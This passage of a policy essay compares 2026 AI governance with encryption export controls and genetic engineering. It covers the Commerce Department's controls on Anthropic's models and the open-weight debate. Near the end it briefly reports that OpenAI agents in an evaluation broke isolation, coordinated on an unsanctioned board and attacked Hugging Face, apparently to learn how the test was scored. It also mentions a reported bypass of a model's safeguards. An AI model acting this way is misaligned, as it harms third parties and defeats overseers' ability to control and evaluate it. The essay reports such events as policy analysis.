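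On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The partners were US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

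The government and Anthropic disagree about why this happened, and Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both versions in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks thought the weakness could help someone operate a cyberweapon. By this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused.

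In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the weakness narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also objected that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

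The way the dispute ended doesn't show who was right. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them, according to a DW report citing a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic could have agreed because it had a serious flaw to repair, or only because it wanted its best products back on the market.

### When is using a model an export?

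Commerce relied on two legal grounds, as Mayer Brown explains. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Its regulations also let it require a company to get a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials can do this by letter, with immediate effect and without public consultation. They had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

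Applying these powers to a hosted model was new. Export law covers technology as well as goods. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign employee in California, for example, the law treats this as an export to the employee's own country. Rozenshtein argues that a control on Anthropic's weights alone would have fitted this law best, but it would not have affected ordinary customers, because the weights of a hosted model never leave the company's servers. It would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

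Commerce instead treated remote access to the models as the export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if they transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for using rules about military intelligence in particular countries to require a license for every foreign person.

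The government did have an argument, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of a model's answers, such as those that would help with a cyberattack. That would justify controlling those answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block them, which was in dispute.

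No court resolved the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, noted in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

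### Where the encryption parallel holds

In both cases, the government avoided a final decision on how far its powers extended. It settled with Bernstein before the full Ninth Circuit could rule, and it withdrew the June order before a judge could rule on Legion's claim. Companies that host AI models therefore still do not know whether Commerce could lawfully send another such letter. In November, the department adopted the same view of remote access for advanced chips, this time in a public rule.

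Both sets of controls also collapsed quickly once they met serious resistance. The encryption controls had lasted two decades but were mostly gone a few years after the 1996 report, and the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. The government gave up most of its encryption controls because it had lost the argument, but in June it got commitments from Anthropic before lifting its controls, so officials could reasonably say that the controls had worked.

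The parallel on commercial cost is plausible but hard to measure. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from the shutdown that depending on American AI is risky. They point out that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and promoted it as free of borders. Z.ai must have built the model before the order, so the order can explain only how Z.ai promoted it. Graylin and Rosenwasser give no figures for any customers or revenue Anthropic lost in June. The National Research Council had somewhat better evidence on encryption because it could look back over years of sales.

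William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls in the 1990s, sees the same pattern in both cases. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he lists encryption among several technologies for which strict American controls encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. But he also thinks loose controls let dangerous technology reach China and Russia, and that there may be no right answer. This is a problem for Vermeer's second lesson, because Vermeer tells governments to find ways to avoid a conflict between security and commerce but gives little help to an official who faces a real one.

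His emphasis on consensus is more useful here. Anthropic had already said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it used a fair and transparent process set out in law. The two sides thus agreed on the principle but disagreed about the procedure, which is roughly what the 1979 talks had settled for cryptography research. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for companies and officials to work together on new models, but the process had no agreed test for when a model was too dangerous to sell. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for evaluating risks and choosing proportionate remedies.

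By October the administration had a framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as de facto licensing. The administration had not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The encryption consensus broke down partly because companies felt excluded from decisions, and an unpublished framework gives companies reason to make the same complaint.

### Hosted and open-weight models

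The parallel fails on the point most important to Vermeer's first lesson. Anthropic switched off two models worldwide within hours. The NSA could never have done this to OpenPGP, because users had their own copies and could keep running them without permission.

Vermeer's single category of nonphysical assets does not account for this difference between hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model is in practice a service, and a government can restrict it by giving orders to one company with known premises. Vermeer's warning about encryption therefore applies to open-weight models but much less to hosted ones.

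Control over a hosted model still has limits. If someone steals the weights, the developer cannot switch off the stolen copy. And ordering one model shut down achieves little if other models can do the same things, as Anthropic said they could in this case.

Once a developer has published weights, far fewer options remain. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. However, another article in Lawfare explains that US export regulations exclude "published" information. When the Biden administration briefly placed some model weights under export control in January 2025, it exempted those that developers had already published. A company could therefore avoid the rule by publishing its weights, which would also make them available to the foreign governments the rule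 was meant to stop.

Officials would therefore have to act before publication to control open weights, which raises the free-speech question from the Bernstein case. The answer is uncertain. Programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, but nobody reads the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. This is a reason to treat the two differently, and the *Lawfare* analysis that recounts the Bernstein case rejects a general right to distribute weights. Another *Lawfare* article argues instead that language models have a claim to be pure speech because they model expressive activity. If courts agreed, the government could still regulate the models, but it would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule.

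Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections regardless. American courts have generally wanted licenses that restrict speech to come with clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. These protections would be sensible even if weights turn out not to be speech, because they would make a license refusal more likely to survive in court and give developers a reason to apply for a license before releasing weights, which nobody could recall afterward.

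## Genetic engineering: the model proposed for AI that is dangerous and easy to develop

Vermeer's alternative to controls like those on encryption comes from biology, where researchers twice tried to restrain their own work. He considers the first attempt a success and the second a failure.

### Asilomar and the city of Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered microbe might escape and cause cancer, or that dangerous bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics. Many leading scientists stopped their experiments voluntarily. A small group led by Paul Berg of Stanford then called for a worldwide moratorium on certain experiments until researchers understood the hazards better. Some critics thought this overcautious, but by Berg's own account every academic and industrial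 laboratory complied.

In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide whether to lift the moratorium. Vermeer notes that lawyers, journalists and officials attended as well as scientists, and that the Soviet Union sent five delegates. The participants agreed that research should continue under specific restrictions. Their recommendations became the core of the rules that the National Institutes of Health issued in June 1976 for the researchers it funded. In Vermeer's account, researchers raised the alarm, and trusted bodies such as the National Academies organized the response and wrote down norms that the researchers already shared.

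Aidinoff and Kaiser read the same history differently in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They describe Asilomar as a small part of a much larger process and say that almost everyone there was a life scientist. On the evening the federal rules came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA. The city then set up a review board and threatened to ban all the research if the board could not agree on rules that the city council would accept.

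The board met in public twice a week through the autumn of 1976, and scientists explained their experiments to nonspecialists. It asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. The council passed an ordinance in February 1977, two years after Asilomar. Several other university towns wrote their own rules. Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry, so strict local rules evidently did not drive the business away.

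Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing by experts is not enough, and that oversight must include people outside the research community and be reviewed regularly. Their evidence shows that residents did not trust scientists to decide alone, but it does not show that the scientists' own rules would have let anything dangerous out. It still fills a gap in Vermeer's account. The Cambridge researchers had a reason to accept inspections they had not proposed, because they were bargaining with a council that could have closed their laboratories.

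### The edited babies and the split that followed

By 2013 scientists had a more precise editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, which made it feasible to change the DNA of human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit. Researchers soon called for a pause, and the scientific community agreed to one in 2015, according to Gladstone Institutes' *Scientists Comment on Claim of Gene-Edited Babies*. But in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Other researchers knew about the work but did not stop it. A court sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, then about $430,000, and revealed that there was a third child, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*.

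In March 2019 a group that included Berg proposed a global moratorium. Countries would keep the right to make their own decisions but would voluntarily promise not to approve any clinical use for a fixed period. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum* records that sixty-two scientists, bioethicists and biotechnology executives wrote to the US health secretary in support of a moratorium. Many other leading scientists called a moratorium unnecessary and unhelpful. Reports from the US national academies with Britain's Royal Society in 2020, and from the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2021, did not strictly recommend one but set out governance measures and criteria for clinical trials.

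Vermeer attributes the contrast mainly to embryo editing's larger community, stronger commercial interests and ethical questions. Evidence can settle whether particular experiments are safe, which is what the recombinant DNA researchers were arguing about, but not whether anyone should choose a descendant's genes at all.

The order of events doesn't fit this explanation well. The open split over a moratorium came after the births, and if scientists really had agreed to pause in 2015, He Jiankui broke an existing consensus. A large and wealthy field has more potential defectors, and a single defector was enough. This reading is more worrying for AI, because broad agreement may not stop one defector from doing what the agreement was meant to prevent.

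### Heritable editing in 2026

The restraint has held better since 2018 than Vermeer's judgment that it failed might suggest. The only known births still appear to be the three from He's experiment. But much of that restraint is now required by law. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reports that China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Japan's parliament also banned it in July 2026, with penalties of up to ten years in prison, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Japanese scientists may still do basic research on embryos if they submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days.

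For about a decade, the US Congress has attached a rider of roughly 100 words to its yearly spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any clinical study involving edited embryos. This in effect makes pregnancies from edited embryos illegal. The rules are less settled in other countries. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew its guidance on heritable editing in 2025 after objections, and a national consultation began in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

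No treaty links these laws. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* describes international summit statements, expert reports and guidance, which have force only where countries adopt them. In its 2021 framework, the WHO called for a review after three years, but nobody had published one by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that two bioethicists called in a medical journal for enforceable international rules.

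Companies are now challenging this restraint. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) names several American startups that want to edit embryos. Preventive has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. A founder of Nucleostream told a conference in California that with enough money "you could probably get this done" abroad in 12 to 24 months. Origin Genomics, founded in March 2026, says it will work only in the United States and under independent ethics oversight. It was testing its technology on cells in September, according to Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

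In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organizations called for a ten-year global moratorium. They also wanted to deny funding, equipment and materials to anyone who went ahead without approval (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force. The organizations repeated it that November in response to the startups (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). The head of one of the organizations and a co-author repeated it again in August 2026 (Smith and Hunt, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*).

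Academic norms are under strain as well. In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported editing one-cell human embryos with a more precise technique, with no intention of starting a pregnancy. Most of the embryos ended up with different DNA in different cells. Alexis Komor, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" that had limited such work in American universities. Egli denies that the work opens the way to enhancement, because the method proved toxic to embryos and nobody could justify using it without a medical need.

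Scientists still largely agree that the technique is too dangerous to use in a pregnancy. The organizers of the 2023 international summit said so, though one of them, the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, told Undark that the technology is "getting there". Because this agreement rests on safety, it will weaken as the technique improves. The ethical dispute will then be harder to avoid, especially because medical demand is tiny. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples certain to pass on such a disorder to every embryo. Most other couples at risk can screen their embryos instead.

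### Scenario 3 and the closer match

In scenario 3, where AI is dangerous and easy to develop, Vermeer expects governments to be tempted to act aggressively and warns that controls might backfire, as they did with encryption. He instead suggests building norms and guidelines through bodies that companies and academics already trust, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Science Foundation and the National Academies. An international organization might follow the WHO's model. He concedes that agreement on some activities may be impossible, particularly where ethics is involved.

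AI of this kind, though, has more in common with encryption than with genetic engineering. In the table below, the AI column is inferred from Vermeer's description of the scenario and his view that AI is dual use. The other two columns are his.

| | AI in scenario 3 | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks to safety or security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | No (as of 1975) |
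| High barriers to entry for developers | No | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | No | No | Yes |

The best defense of recommending genetic engineering, even though encryption is more similar to AI, is that norms also made encryption policy work for a time. That policy rested on the 1979 agreement until officials let it lapse and relied on controls. Encryption therefore supports building norms too, and genetic engineering offers a fuller example of how to do it. Genetic engineering is also more similar to AI than it looks, because it would match on three characteristics instead of two if its 1975 entry for dual use were changed to "Yes".

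Cambridge could inspect laboratories, and Japan can punish a clinic that implants an embryo, because the work happens in a particular place and involves things people can see. Norms in scenario 3 would have to work without such enforcement, which is the serious remaining mismatch between genetic engineering and AI. The scenario also lacks the condition that Vermeer thinks helped most in the 1970s, a small community of researchers who knew one another. If dangerous AI is easy to develop, its developers will be more like the genetic engineering field of 2018, or an even larger group.

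The history of the lie detector suggests that when anyone can use a technology, expert disapproval does little to limit it except where a judge can enforce that disapproval. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount how scientists repeatedly helped keep polygraph results out of American courts. Yet employers outside the federal government gave more than a million tests a year for hiring alone, according to a 1983 estimate.

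### How close AI is to scenario 3

By late 2026 dangerous AI had become easier to obtain but not easy to develop. The best open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December. It passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85 percent for Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026). Kimi beat Ergo on two coding tests, so the best open-weight models are probably closer to Opus than Ergo is, though Opus is not Anthropic's strongest model.

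All of these developers are well-funded companies. Vermeer's table has a row for barriers to developing a technology but none for barriers to acquiring it, and a criminal can now download an open-weight model without being able to train one. Governance is partly helped by the fact that few companies can train a leading open-weight model, perhaps few enough for a conference like Asilomar to work. But there may be less time to agree on rules. Cambridge took two years after Asilomar to settle its own, while an open-weight model may match today's hosted ones within months.

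Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is one example of voluntary restraint. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with the data and enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in.

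This is a concession, since a lower score puts a company at a disadvantage in a competitive market. But it was one company's decision about one kind of misuse. The standard did not come from an outside body like the National Institutes of Health, which set the rules for recombinant DNA, and nothing obliges Moonshot's rivals to follow it or Moonshot to apply it to its next model.

### Can a moratorium work without agreement?

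Vermeer thinks a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed while people disagree about the risks it is meant to address. He notes that developers, including many who had written or signed the 2023 open letter, promptly ignored the pause it proposed. He thinks an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risks might change this, though a pause would probably still need trusted organizations to turn agreement into rules.

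Genome editing supports a narrower version of the claim. Scientists agreed that the technique was unsafe but not on whether to call for a moratorium, yet the American rider has lasted about a decade. Agreement on the danger may therefore be enough if a legislature is willing to act.

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. This was roughly the kind of incident Vermeer had in mind. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluators scored the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles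 Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

No pause followed the break-in. Leaders of the major companies spoke publicly in favor of slowing down, and in September several of them asked the United Nations for regulation, but the break-in may not have been the reason. The companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic announced another in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The episode is not a decisive test of Vermeer's claim, because the break-in was far from a catastrophe and alarmed mostly people who already followed AI.

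Agreement on the risk has probably grown since 2024, at least among developers, but there is still little agreement on how large the danger is or how to determine this. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July, but called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The biologists of 1975 did not know how large their risk was either, but they could agree on precautions such as containment. AI developers have no precautions that simple to agree on.

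AI companies also face a legal obstacle that Berg's group did not, because they sell competing products. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

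Whether or not the suit has merit, it changes the advice for scenario 3. Vermeer treats consensus among developers as the main requirement for a moratorium, but companies that reach consensus privately may have to defend it in court. They would be safer with a pause that a government orders or that they negotiate with official permission. Public bodies would then have a larger role than the one Vermeer describes, which is mainly to record what researchers already believe.
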